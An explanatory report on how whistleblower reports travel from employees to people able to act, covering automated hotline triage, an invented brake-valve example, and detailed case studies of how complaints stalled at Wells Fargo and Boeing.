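# Whistleblower channels that reach a person without automated filtering

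## How a report travels from an employee to someone who can act

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger that they learned of through their work. A speak-up channel is any route that an organisation or authority offers for these reports, such as a telephone hotline, a web form, a named director or an ombudsperson. An ombudsperson works outside the ordinary chain of command and can take the concerns they receive to the top of the organisation. Some employers open these channels by choice, but *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires European Union member states to ensure that private employers with 50 or more workers have one.

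Organisations learn a good deal about their own misconduct from employees' reports. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys fraud investigators every two years about cases they have worked on. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds. Tips first revealed 43% of them, and internal audit, the next most common source, revealed 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips.

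Those figures cover fraud, not safety, and only fraud that somebody detected. They give the share of known frauds in which a tip worked, which is quite different from the share of tips that work. A warning can fail at several points between the employee and a person with the power to act, and software now has a hand in many of them. Anyone who builds, chooses, uses or judges a channel therefore needs to know which arrangements ensure that a person able to act reads the reporter's own words. (Whistleblowers become "reporters" once they have made a report.)

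### Internal and external, confidential and anonymous

An internal channel leads to someone who answers to the organisation, such as a manager or the compliance department. An external channel leads to an outside authority, usually a regulator. An employer may hire another firm to run its hotline, but a call to that firm is still an internal report because the employer receives it.

Reports also differ in who knows the reporter's name. *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), distinguishes three cases. In open whistleblowing, the reporter does not hide their identity. In confidential whistleblowing, the recipient knows who the reporter is but tells only those who need to know, unless the reporter consents or the law requires more. In anonymous whistleblowing, the recipient never learns the reporter's name. ISO reviewed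 the guidelines in 2026 and kept them as the current version.

Confidential and anonymous reporting are different, and confusing them, as people often do, can cause harm. A confidential reporter depends on the discretion of everyone who handles the file. An anonymous reporter has less to fear from a careless handler, but an investigator can ask them questions only if the channel can send messages back. Leaving out a name also doesn't guarantee much protection if only two or three people could have seen what the report describes.

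### One complaint and its seven steps

Marta is a technician at a company that makes brake valves for buses. She, the company and all numbers about them below are invented. Valves that leak in the cold pass the bench test at her plant because the quality manager has told her shift to warm them first. If she is right, some buses will brake badly on winter mornings. Hers is therefore a serious report, meaning one that, if true, describes danger to life or widespread illegality. Seven steps lead from what she knows to a change at the plant that she hears about: the decision to speak, intake, classification, routing, investigation, the summary for the board, and feedback to her.

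Marta may never make the complaint. She may fear retaliation, which is dismissal, demotion, harassment or other harm done to someone for making a report. She may also doubt that anyone will act. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found fear of retaliation in at least 43% of their cases and doubt about action in at least 40%. Their sample includes only well-known whistleblowers, all of whom eventually spoke up, so it cannot show how often either worry keeps people silent for good.

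A protected disclosure is a report whose content, recipient and manner meet a law's conditions for protecting the person who made it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes two usual conditions, that the law covers the topic and that the whistleblower follows the established reporting procedure. If Marta cannot tell whether the law covers warmed valves, she has one more reason to wait. The company may even take her silence as good news. The *2026 State of Ethics Hotlines Report* (2026), from the compliance software vendor Mitratech, lists signs that a company should worry about a quiet hotline, including a rise in safety incidents and concerns that surface in exit interviews instead.

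If Marta does speak, her complaint can get lost at intake, the step at which a person or a program receives the report and turns it into a record. She might tell her supervisor. ACFE found that 32% of whistleblowers who went to a person instead of a formal channel told their direct supervisor first. If the supervisor writes nothing down, nobody further up can tell that a report is missing. If Marta rings the hotline instead, the operator might type "employee disagrees with valve test procedure". That record leaves out the cold, the leak and the warming. The European Union's directive sensibly requires an organisation that writes up a call to offer the reporter the chance to check and correct the text.

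Triage comes next. Someone classifies the report, ranks it by urgency, and either sends it to a handler or closes it. Classification and routing count as two steps here because each can go wrong separately.

At the classification stage, a report can get the wrong label. Marta's account describes her argument with the quality manager before it gets to the valves. A hurried handler files it under "workplace conflict", which has a 30-day reply target (an invented figure), when a brake defect would have required a phone call that afternoon. ISO sensibly suggests that triage should weigh the likelihood and severity of harm, but a handler can only weigh harm they recognise, and someone from human resources may not know what a cold leak does to a brake.

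The correct label can be just as dangerous. If the handler chooses "product quality", the company's routing table may send every such report to the head of quality at the plant concerned, who is the person Marta accuses. He can close the case, explain it away, or work out who wrote the report, since only three technicians (also an invented detail) use that bench. The EU directive requires an impartial person or department to follow up reports, but a routing table organised by topic doesn't show whether the person responsible for a topic is also the person accused, so somebody has to read the report to find out.

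Suppose the complaint gets past him and reaches an investigator, who has to establish the facts independently. She finds one leaking batch, has the company scrap it, and closes the case as a single incident. Eight months earlier, a technician at another plant had also complained about leaks, and a handler had filed that complaint under "supplier defects". Nothing in either file links the two complaints. The same fault at two plants would suggest an instruction from above rather than a bad batch.

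Someone who spots the resemblance can make the opposite error of merging the two reports as duplicates and closing the later one with the earlier. The EU directive lets member states allow their authorities to close repetitive reports, but only if those reports add no meaningful new information to a past report whose procedures have concluded. This test is demanding because somebody has to read the second report closely to know whether it adds anything, as Marta's does by mentioning the instruction to warm the valves.

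The board is above the investigator. In many companies, the relevant directors are those on the audit committee, who are independent and oversee the accounts and the auditors. In listed US companies, they also oversee procedures for certain complaints. Once a quarter, they receive a one-page report on the hotline. This quarter's page lists 61 reports, with 54 closed and nine about product quality, including Marta's. (The figures in this example are invented.) Every figure on the page is correct, but no director could learn from it that buses may be unable to stop.

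Even proven wrongdoing often fails to reach the board or an audit committee. ACFE found that after a fraud was discovered, management heard about it in 64% of cases, the board of directors in 25% and an independent audit committee in 13%. Some of the organisations will have had no such committee, and a small fraud doesn't usually need the board's attention. But investigators had already looked into these frauds, and unproven complaints seem unlikely to reach either body more often.

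The last step is feedback. The EU directive requires an organisation to acknowledge an internal report within seven days of receipt and, within three months of the acknowledgement, to tell the employee what it has done or plans to do and why. An automatic e-mail would seem to satisfy the wording of the first requirement, because the article that sets it does not require anyone to have read the report.

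If Marta hears nothing more, the company loses as well. She cannot point out that "workplace conflict" is the wrong label, or send the temperature readings she kept. Her colleagues, who know that she complained, learn that complaining gets no response. She may also take her complaint outside the company. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one to somebody outside. Famous cases probably exaggerate this shift, since complaints that a company settles quietly rarely become well known.

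### What software does at each step

Automated intake is software that interviews reporters, or that transcribes, translates, summarises, classifies, ranks, merges, routes or closes their reports. Vendors now offer tools for all seven steps. The fullest description is NAVEX's *Where AI fits in whistleblowing and incident management*, an undated page from a hotline vendor. Case IQ's *AI in Compliance* and Ethena's *Where does your hotline sit on the AI maturity curve?*, both also from vendors, add detail on the routing step and the decision to speak. The table lists the vendors' claims alongside the ways Marta's complaint could fail.

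| Step | How the complaint can stop | What vendors say software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to speak | She never makes it | Tell an employee whether something is reportable (Ethena) |
| Intake | It gets lost | Interview the reporter, with questions that adapt to the answers (NAVEX) |
| Classification | It gets the wrong label | Suggest an issue type or risk category (NAVEX) |
| Routing | It goes to the person accused | Send reports to "the right people" (Case IQ); look for accused employees under variant spellings of their names (NAVEX) |
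| Investigation | Someone treats it as a single incident | Summarise evidence and point to related cases (NAVEX) |
| Board summary | It disappears into a total | Answer compliance leaders' questions about case data, with summaries and charts (NAVEX) |
| Feedback | Nobody answers | Translate messages between investigator and reporter (NAVEX) |

These descriptions come from sales material, not measurements. Some of the functions would clearly have helped Marta. A program that links related cases might have connected the two plants, and a check for accused employees might have kept her report away from the quality manager. NAVEX also insists that investigators review what the software suggests and make every decision themselves. Whether they do so in practice depends on how many reports are waiting and how easily they can open the originals. A handler who accepts the suggested labels for forty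 reports in a morning is in effect letting the software classify them.

It is unclear how many organisations let software sort their hotline reports. In NAVEX's 2026 survey, presented in *What do we know about AI adoption in risk and compliance?*, 27% of respondents used AI to support investigations and 41% used it for programme reporting and analytics. Compliance Week and konaAI's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026) found that about 30% of compliance teams did not yet use AI. Neither survey gives a figure for triage.

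### Why receipt matters and where it stops helping

Marta writes, "The valves leak below minus ten, so we warm them up and then they pass." The intake record has "concern about valve testing", the case list has "product quality", and the board's page has the number nine. Each summary is accurate, but ordinary shortening has removed the leak, without anyone needing to lie or be careless.

Direct human receipt means that a named person with power to act, or to compel others to act, reads the reporter's own words, however any software assessed the report. A bypass route is one where no manager or software can stop, rewrite or down-rank a report before that person reads it. A missed report is a serious report that nobody able to act reads in time because triage closed it, merged it or ranked it too low.

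Nobody can act on a warning that hasn't reached them in some form. The case for delivering the reporter's own words is a little weaker but still strong. A director could stop the shipments after reading a good summary, but a director who has only the summary cannot tell whether it is good.

A report that reaches the director may still not lead to action. She may not believe Marta's sentence, or she may lack the engineering knowledge to see what it implies. She may understand it but worry about the delivery contract. She may also forward it, in good faith, to the head of quality. Staff at Wells Fargo and Boeing raised concerns that the companies recorded but did not deal with in time.

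A company can test receipt with a seeded report, a realistic test report that someone submits to see whether it reaches a person, how fast and in what form. It has no comparable test for what a director will do with a real warning that would lose the company a contract.

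## Tracing where complaints stopped at Wells Fargo

For more than a decade, employees in Wells Fargo branches tried to meet sales goals by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank ranked branches and districts against each other, and many employees believed they would lose their jobs if they missed their goals. Some moved a customer's money into a new account without permission to make the account look used, a practice known as simulated funding. In September 2016 the bank settled with two federal regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney. Between January 2011 and March 2016 it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over sales practices.

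Other employees had complained throughout. The bank's hotline, the EthicsLine, took named or anonymous reports by phone and online. The fullest account of what happened to those complaints is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four independent directors oversaw with the law firm Shearman & Sterling. The firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors were judging their own board, and one of the four had chaired its risk committee during the events, so their account of what the board knew needs some caution.

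Of the seven steps that Marta's complaint went through, the first two mostly worked at Wells Fargo, and the failures came at later steps. Employees spoke up in large numbers, and the bank kept records of what they reported.

### The warning of August 2004

Staff at the bank used the word "gaming" for manipulating or misrepresenting sales to earn a bonus or meet a goal. Internal Investigations, which looked into employee misconduct, had 63 gaming cases in 2000 and expected 680 in 2004. Dismissals rose from 21 to a projected 223 over the same period.

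In August 2004 a manager in that group wrote a report on the causes. The manager concluded that employees felt they could not meet their sales goals without gaming the system, and that they cheated because they feared for their jobs. Judges hearing unemployment insurance cases had disparaged the bank's incentives. Two other banks had revised their sales incentives and then dismissed far fewer people. The manager recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or eliminating sales goals and stop threatening to dismiss employees who missed them.

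The report went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer, Michael Bacon (later the head of corporate security), the branch network's human resources staff and its head of sales development. Staff discussed it at an offsite meeting in October. In December, the task force working on the problem sent a memorandum to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, and another senior executive, but left out the contents of the August report. The directors found no evidence that anyone escalated the report.

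So the bank had reached the investigation step and done it well. Somebody had looked past the individual cases and found essentially the same cause that the directors found 13 years later. The warning never reached the people who could change the goals, and everyone who had received it by then was a person in a senior job.

### Thousands of cases, one employee at a time

Wells Fargo's directors had consultants count the allegations of sales misconduct in the bank's investigations database. The quarterly number rose from 288 in mid-2007 to 1,469 at the end of 2013. The bank grew a great deal during that period by merging with Wachovia, but allegations per employee still nearly tripled. Investigations of sales misconduct ended in 935 dismissals and resignations in 2011 and 1,142 in 2012.

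An investigator usually had to decide whether a particular banker had opened a particular account without consent. If so, the banker generally lost their job and the bank closed the case. In December 2013 the audit department rated the bank's detection of sales violations "Effective" because staff found violations, investigated them and dismissed those responsible. Nobody in the department interviewed bankers to find out why there were so many violations.

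Shearman & Sterling later read 1,341 of the files, chosen to include many managers and so not a random sample. Most of the employees had admitted what they did, and they often blamed pressure to sell. In 2011, bankers and tellers dismissed from one Californian branch wrote to the chief executive, John Stumpf, that their managers had condoned the practice and that it was happening across the branch network. Over the years Stumpf received many complaints about sales pressure, which he or his assistants passed to subordinates without following up.

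Senior people did look at totals, which can be reassuring. In February 2013 Bacon sent the figures of 935 and 1,142 to the head of human resources, who later did not recall reading his report in detail. Late that year Stumpf learned that the branch network was dismissing about 1% of its employees annually for sales violations. He took this as good news because he thought it meant that 99% were doing their jobs properly. But the 1% included only people the bank had caught, and the dismissals accumulated from year to year.

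In July 2012 Bacon tried to raise the alarm by emailing senior audit staff, among others, about a spike in serious cases, with EthicsLine reports, complaint letters to executives and confirmed fraud all increasing. Audit did not follow up. One recipient said he had assumed Bacon was dealing with it, partly because the email mentioned that Bacon's investigators were working with the branch network on root causes. That was a reasonable assumption for one person to make, but the warning would go unanswered if every recipient made it.

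The same email included a forwarded message from Claudia Russ Anderson, the branch network's risk officer. She had objected that Bacon's draft for the board's audit committee made the increase look much worse than it was. Bacon told his colleagues that she often challenged the wording of these reports. An executive from the division under suspicion could therefore dispute the text before the directors saw it, which a bypass route is meant to prevent.

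### How accurate labels hid the customers

From 2008 the investigations database had a category named "Customer Consent" for allegations that an employee had sold a product without the customer's knowledge or agreement. These made up 39% of all sales allegations between 2008 and early 2016. The label was clear enough that any director who saw it at the top of a list would have understood that customers were involved.

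One level up, the cases were labeled "sales integrity violations", a term that also covered employees swapping credit for a sale among themselves, which cost customers nothing. Several executives told Shearman & Sterling that they had pictured young staff gaming a bonus scheme without affecting customers.

At the next level, Wells Fargo's audit committee received a quarterly summary of the suspicious activity reports that banks must send the government about possible crimes. As of 2009 the summary had 21 categories, most of which had nothing to do with employees. Sales cases fell under "False Statement", and only some of the summaries specifically mentioned sales integrity.

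The labels "Customer Consent", "sales integrity violation" and "False Statement" all accurately describe a banker forging a signature to open an account, but only the first shows that a customer never agreed to it.

But some labels were wrong. An outside vendor gave EthicsLine cases their first category, and bank examiners who sampled 14 cases in 2010 found that the vendor often chose the wrong one. That finding comes from *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020), an audit of the bank's regulator by the Treasury Department's Office of Inspector General. The bank's investigators had to correct the categories before they reported to the audit committee.

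The bank also used labels to decide which complaints to log for the board. The evidence comes from the regulator's case against David Julian, the bank's chief auditor from 2013 to 2016. In *Recommended Decision*, the administrative law judge, McNeil (2022), described six EthicsLine reports that an employee had emailed to Julian. The decision was a recommendation to the regulator, not a final ruling, but the emails and Julian's testimony are informative whatever the outcome.

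Four of the six emails had "Accounting Irregularities" in the subject line, though at least two of those were not about accounting in the usual sense. One was about a customer who received a debit card for an account she had not opened. In the other, an employee reported that a manager in New Jersey threatened staff and told them to hit 200% of their sales goal every day at any cost.

Two other emails included a note that the report would not be logged for the board. The first report alleged that a salesperson had opened an account without the customer's consent. According to the note, it did not seem to involve a misrepresented audit or misconduct by auditors. The second was a complaint about a district manager in Deltona, Florida, and the reason given was that it seemed related to the sales environment she had created. This test probably reflected the rules for audit committees of listed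 companies, which concern complaints about accounting and auditing. But it excluded complaints about sales practices, which the board most needed to hear about.

The Deltona complaint also shows a routing problem. The employee who forwarded it had found five more EthicsLine reports about sales integrity from the same town, all from the previous seven weeks. Two had gone to corporate investigators and three to "Sales Quality", apparently the team of that name inside the branch network, so the division was researching complaints about trouble that its own goals were causing.

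### What reached the board

The audit committee received information about sales practices in quarterly reports of 50 to 150 pages that also covered money laundering, the merger and many other subjects. Most of these reports mentioned sales allegations. But the executive overview at the front of the committee's papers, included regularly since 2005, mentioned sales conduct only twice before 2014, and the "highlights" page added in 2013 never mentioned it.

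Management also gave the board a quarterly list of the bank's top risks, typically 20 to 40. Despite ten years of internal complaints, sales practices did not appear on the list until early 2014, a few weeks after the *Los Angeles Times* published its second article on the subject.

Wells Fargo's directors considered the earlier lack of emphasis unsurprising because the sums involved were too small to affect the bank's accounts. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, was more critical. A separate division of the agency reviewed its supervision of the bank. According to the resulting report, *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), the board had received regular reports since 2005 showing that sales violations were the largest source of EthicsLine cases and dismissals.

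Both versions can be true, since a fact may be on page 90 without anyone drawing attention to it. But the OCC's point weakens the directors' defence. Directors should ask about the largest category in a hotline report even when its financial effect is small, and one of them could have asked to read a few of the complaints.

In May 2015 Los Angeles sued the bank, and the board's risk committee wanted to know how many employees had lost their jobs. A draft presentation put the figure at about 1% of branch employees in both 2013 and 2014, but somebody removed it during a call between the branch network and the lawyers. None of the participants interviewed remembered why, but emails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, had argued that the figure was unreliable. The head of Internal Investigations had defended the data, which showed 1,229 departures in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

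The committee heard instead that 230 people had been fired. That number came from a single investigation, which had looked only at employees who made at least 50 improper changes to customers' phone numbers within three months. (Employees changed the numbers so that the bank could not reach customers for satisfaction surveys.) Several directors left the meeting believing that the problem was mostly confined to Southern California. The audit committee got accurate annual figures in May 2016, and the directors learned the full total, about 5,300, only through the settlement that September.

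### The regulator's question and the tests it did not run

The OCC had seen the same complaints more than five years before that meeting. In December 2009, one of its examiners read an EthicsLine report with 521 complaints about sales integrity. On 13 January 2010, examiners asked Tolstedt about the high number. She replied that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated and dealt with.

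Published accounts give different numbers for the complaints at this time.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 521 | Sales-integrity complaints to the EthicsLine, January to September 2009 | Treasury OIG |
| 667 | The same kind of complaint, as of the fourth quarter of 2009 | Treasury OIG |
| 700 | Whistleblower cases that examiners raised on 13 January 2010 | OCC |
| 707 | Sales and incentive cases still awaiting resolution in a June 2010 summary | Treasury OIG |

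The first two figures appear to be running totals for the same year, so they don't conflict, and adding them would count most complaints twice. The related dismissals and resignations also rise, from 180 to 242. The origin of the 700 is unclear, but it may well be 667 rounded up. The 707 is a backlog from several months after the meeting, so the examiners cannot have meant it, though someone writing about the meeting in 2017 could have confused the two.

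Tolstedt's answer was plausible, because a hotline that people trust attracts more reports, but widespread fraud would produce the same number of complaints. Examiners could have distinguished between these explanations by checking a few dozen complaints to see whether customers had agreed to the accounts, and asking the bankers why they had opened them. The OCC's reviewers found no evidence that examiners looked for the cause of the complaints or required the bank to analyse it.

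Examiners had several later chances, but they reduced or dropped each planned test. In 2010 they sampled 14 EthicsLine cases from every type of complaint and found the outcomes satisfactory. In 2011 they dropped a planned review of the whistleblower process because they had covered it in 2010. They replaced a 66-day review of pay below executive level with a 20-day review of how the bank's own auditors covered pay. In 2013 they examined how the bank handled EthicsLine allegations but did not test any, citing the complexity of the area and a shortage of staff. In the resulting letter, sent in January 2014 after both *Los Angeles Times* articles were in print, they said they had found nothing in the branch incentive scheme that would encourage aggressive selling.

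Examiners later told Treasury OIG that they had other priorities after the financial crisis, that deposit accounts had never been a high risk for banks, and that Wells Fargo had a solid reputation. Management's explanations had also seemed reasonable and unrehearsed to them. These are understandable reasons for not starting with sales practices, but poor reasons for accepting an executive's account of complaints about her own division.

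Some employees went directly to the regulator, but it seems reports could get lost there much as they did inside the bank. Between March 2012 and September 2016, the OCC's customer assistance staff passed 14 whistleblower cases about Wells Fargo's sales practices to the examiners. The OCC's reviewers found no documents for eight of them in the examiners' filing system. Three systems held whistleblower cases, and the only one that listed them all did not record their outcomes.

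In May 2017 the OCC introduced a process in which a single office records, tracks and follows up whistleblower reports, which people can make by phone as well as in writing. Examiners must analyse complaints and whistleblower cases at a large bank at least once a year. OCC officials told Treasury OIG that staff have 30 days to close a case and usually meet that deadline. The annual analysis is more valuable than the deadline because it requires someone to look at the cases together, and slow closing was never the problem with the Wells Fargo complaints.

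### Whether the bank punished people who complained

The employee who complained about Deltona was afraid of being found out. According to the report in McNeil, the district manager required ten approved credit cards a week from each banker, although the formal target was 18 a quarter. She had already told the employee's manager to write the employee up for missing the goal. Nobody else had been singled out this way, so the employee expected the district manager to guess who had complained.

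Wells Fargo's directors reported that a limited review had not identified a pattern of retaliation against people who complained about sales practices. The review was unfinished, and its details make the finding less reassuring than it sounds:

- From a list of 115 possible whistleblower cases that the bank's own legal team had compiled, the lawyers chose ten files that might concern sales. They saw no documents suggesting deliberate retaliation.
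- They asked 11 former employees for interviews. Three agreed.
- They found nine descriptions of possible retaliation in reports to the audit committee, and had not finished with seven of them.
- The bank's outside employment lawyers examined files on 885 people. Most had presumably qualified by giving their names to the EthicsLine and facing discipline within 12 months; the rest had accused the bank of retaliation in the press. The lawyers marked eight files as raising concerns, and Shearman & Sterling was still checking those.

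Files are a weak place to look for retaliation because a manager who wants to get rid of a complainer is unlikely to write that down. Most people at the bank struggled to meet their goals, so a manager could always cite a missed goal as the reason. A more useful test would compare the rate of discipline among EthicsLine callers with the rate among similar colleagues who had not called. That comparison can't be made from the figure of 885 without also knowing how many callers were not disciplined.

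The Labor Department, which enforces several laws against retaliation, has separately issued orders against Wells Fargo in cases brought by individual employees. These orders do not prove a pattern either, but they concern what happened to particular people, and a review that included interviews with only three former employees gives little reason to discount them.

### What the bank changed

Wells Fargo eliminated its product sales goals for branches in October 2016, 12 years after the manager in Internal Investigations suggested considering it. It also began to email customers shortly after someone opened an account in their name, so they could catch an unauthorised account even if no employee complained.

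Other changes affected the path complaints take. The bank merged its ethics office, Internal Investigations and the oversight of sales complaints into one office, which reports to the full board at least twice a year. Human resources heads in the business divisions now answer to the corporate centre instead of the division they serve. One board committee took on oversight of the EthicsLine, and another was to receive fuller reports on allegations concerning customers.

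These are sensible repairs to routing and to the board summary, but they leave the directors dependent on what management chooses to summarise, because none of the changes the directors listed would show a board member an employee's own words.

### What a human reader would have prevented

Julian is the difficult case for anyone who thinks it is enough for a complaint to reach a person, because he received the warning and was able to act on it. As chief auditor, he could go to the audit committee. He had the Deltona complaint, with a detailed account of the employee's fears, and a covering email that mentioned five similar reports from the same place.

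He testified that he read such reports to understand the issue and to check that the right people had copies. He regarded the six as isolated and unproven, and pointed out that they were not a statistical sample. Bacon had also told him that investigators substantiated only 15 to 20% of EthicsLine complaints. In November 2015, another officer told the audit committee that 75% of sales-integrity investigations were confirming fraud or a breach of policy. The two figures measure different things, since not every complaint leads to an investigation, but the second is a much better guide to how seriously to take a complaint about sales.

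Julian was right that six reports cannot show how common a problem is. Auditors draw samples to find that out. A warning gives someone a reason to draw the sample, and six complaints about the same kind of conduct in several states were reason enough.

A careful reader at intake would therefore have prevented only some of what went wrong at Wells Fargo. They could have corrected the vendor's categories, as the bank's investigators did, recognized that an unordered debit card is not an accounting irregularity, and kept complaints about sales goals away from the division that set them. If the rules had allowed it, they could also have sent the Deltona report to the board. But they could not have made Audit answer Bacon's email, stopped Russ Anderson from disputing the draft figures, or made the OCC test Tolstedt's explanation.

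A reader's position in the organization seems to matter more than whether a person reads the complaints at all. Nearly everyone who read these complaints worked for the bank's management, saw them one at a time, and had a narrower job than looking for what they had in common. An independent director who received a dozen complaints in full each quarter, along with the totals, would have been better placed to spot it. Some evidence suggests that directors would have used this information. When the risk committee heard the figure of 230, which was far too low, its members felt blindsided and its chairman attacked the threshold behind it. But the committee had known since February 2014 that sales practices were a high risk, and for about a year it accepted management's assurances that things were improving.

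## Tracing where safety concerns stopped at Boeing

Safety concerns at Boeing cannot be counted the way Wells Fargo's complaints can. Most of the Wells Fargo complaints went through channels that kept records, but Boeing's employees preferred to take concerns to their managers, who did not record them consistently. The stakes at Boeing were also much higher. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

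Both aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor was wrong, and the software kept pushing the nose down.

The House Transportation Committee investigated how Boeing came to build the aircraft that way and published its findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report drew on 18 months of work, including five hearings, two dozen interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it without the Republicans, so its judgments about blame deserve more caution than the emails and testimony behind them.

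### Three warnings about the 737 MAX

In 2015, while Boeing was still developing the aircraft, one of its engineers asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. It was, but Boeing kept the design because it assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and correct it within seconds. The engineer had asked colleagues a technical question, not filed a complaint, so there was no report that a hotline could have lost. Many serious warnings probably start this way. A speak-up channel can help only if somebody later realises that the answer was inadequate and knows where to take the concern.

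Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, filed an internal ethics complaint only in 2019, after the second MAX crash. It concerned synthetic airspeed, a system on Boeing's 787 that calculates airspeed independently and can help expose a faulty sensor. Ewbank alleged that managers had refused to put it on the MAX because of its cost and the extra training pilots might need. The MAX did lack the system, but the managers' reasons are his allegation. If he is right, people with the authority to accept the idea had rejected it years before anyone complained.

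Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembles the 737. In June 2018 he emailed the head of the 737 programme and recommended stopping the production line, because he thought exhausted employees, working around late parts, were likely to make dangerous mistakes. They met the following month, and the line kept running. Pierson retired in August. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive, and in February 2019 he wrote to the board, less than three weeks before the second crash.

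Pierson's email reached a person directly on the first attempt. But the man who could stop the line was also responsible for the deliveries that a stoppage would have delayed. None of this proves that factory conditions caused either crash. Boeing denied any connection, and the main fault in MCAS was in its design, not its assembly.

At a Senate hearing in April 2024, two speakers gave different explanations for why warnings about the MAX had failed. Javier de Luis, an aeronautics lecturer whose sister died in one of the crashes, argued that somebody would have objected to MCAS if enough people had seen the design. Senator Cantwell, who chaired the committee, replied that whistleblowers had objected and nobody had listened (transcript with Cantwell, 2024, *Opening Statement*).

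Cantwell gave two other examples. Michael Collins, an engineer at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), described how the agency's managers overruled an engineer about the lithium-ion battery in the 787. The FAA later grounded the plane because of battery fires. Martin Bickeboeller complained about components that did not meet FAA standards, and said that a more secure reporting system might have spared him retaliation. Cantwell pointed out that both men were experienced enough to know whom to approach. She relayed their accounts without going through the evidence for either.

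Copying warnings to more people would help if de Luis is right, but if Cantwell is right, those people also need some power over the person who refuses to act. Pierson's case supports Cantwell's view, because the programme head understood the warning and disagreed with it.

### What Boeing's directors had to know

Boeing's shareholders sued on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, over what its directors should have known. Shareholders normally have to ask the board to bring such a case itself. They can skip this step if asking would be futile, for instance because the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability.

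Boeing is a Delaware company, so its directors have a duty of oversight named after a 1996 case, *Caremark*. They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important risks to the board's attention, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. In either case, shareholders who sue must show bad faith, not just carelessness, which makes these suits very hard to win.

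On 7 September 2021, Morgan Zurn, a judge in Delaware's Court of Chancery, let the claim against Boeing's directors proceed and dismissed the claim against its officers. She found that the shareholders had alleged enough to suggest both kinds of breach. According to the allegations, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and directors heard about it when management chose to tell them. The board also had no channel of its own for employees' safety concerns. Listed companies did need a procedure for accounting complaints, so employees had a clearer path to the directors for concerns about accounting than for concerns about safety.

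The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that the shareholders' specific allegations were true and ask whether they would support a claim. People often cite the decision as if she had found the allegations to be true. The directors emphasised the point in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* (2021), noting that the court had only a partial record. The parties then settled, so no trial tested the allegations.

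Under the settlement, which the court approved in 2022, the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million and the defendants admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety, keep the chair and chief executive roles separate, and report publicly on safety each year. It also agreed to provide an ombudsperson, but only for employees who carry out certification work on the FAA's behalf, so a production manager in Pierson's position could not have used the service.

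The board had made its own changes by then. Boeing's 2020 response to the House report cited a permanent safety committee of the board, a new product safety organisation and a reporting line from all its engineers to the chief engineer, Business Jet Traveler reported. These changes gave directors a regular source of information about safety, but whether that information included a mechanic's concern depended on how people lower in the company handled it.

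### More channels than employees could tell apart

Congress had also ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture, and the panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) contains the panel's 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The experts read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions. They also conducted over 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing employees, from line workers to senior executives, as well as one board member and FAA staff.

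The panel's findings are good evidence of how employees saw the system, but they do not show how often it failed. The panel wrote of "many" employees or "a majority" without giving numbers, and confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the published text. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. If it did, the criticism they still offered is stronger evidence.

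Findings 4 to 6 of the FAA panel's report concern reporting. Finding 4 is that the managers who decide an employee's pay, promotions and discipline could also have to investigate safety reports, including reports from their own part of the company. The panel said Boeing's arrangements allowed this but did not describe a case in which it had happened. Even so, the possibility made some employees hesitate to report, and that hesitation can be enough to stop a warning from being raised. The panel recommended an investigation process independent enough for employees to trust that they would not suffer for reporting.

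Boeing launched an online portal called Speak Up in 2019, and its safety documents named the portal as a preferred way to report. In Finding 5, the panel reported that employees did not understand which of the company's reporting systems to use, or when. They doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to go to their managers rather than use any of the systems. Those who did file a report did not always hear the outcome. The panel advised Boeing to explain when to use each system, give timely feedback to people who report, and publicise the changes that resulted from reports.

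The panel also told Boeing to "enhance and better explain" the portal's anonymity. But its timeline of Boeing's reforms described Speak Up as a way to report *confidentially*, which is a different protection. If the portal's reviewers used both words, employees may well have been unsure which protection they were getting.

Employees took most of their safety concerns to their managers. In Finding 6, the panel reported that it could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved these concerns. Managers did not consistently enter them into Boeing's safety management system, the formal process by which the company is supposed to identify hazards, assess risks and check that its remedies work. The panel wanted Boeing to require someone to document, track and resolve even informal reports to supervisors.

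The three findings are worse in combination. An employee who distrusts the portal tells her manager about a hazard. He may have power over her pay and may have caused the problem. If he writes nothing down, a second employee who notices the same hazard appears to be the first to notice it.

The panel's review covers at least four routes inside the company:

| Route | Who could use it | Problem the panel found |
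|---|---|---|
| A manager | Everyone | No consistent record in the safety management system |
| Speak Up, from 2019 | Employees | Distrust of its anonymity and uneven feedback |
| Aviation Safety Action Program, with the machinists' union and the FAA | Machinists in Washington state | Other sites and groups lacked one |
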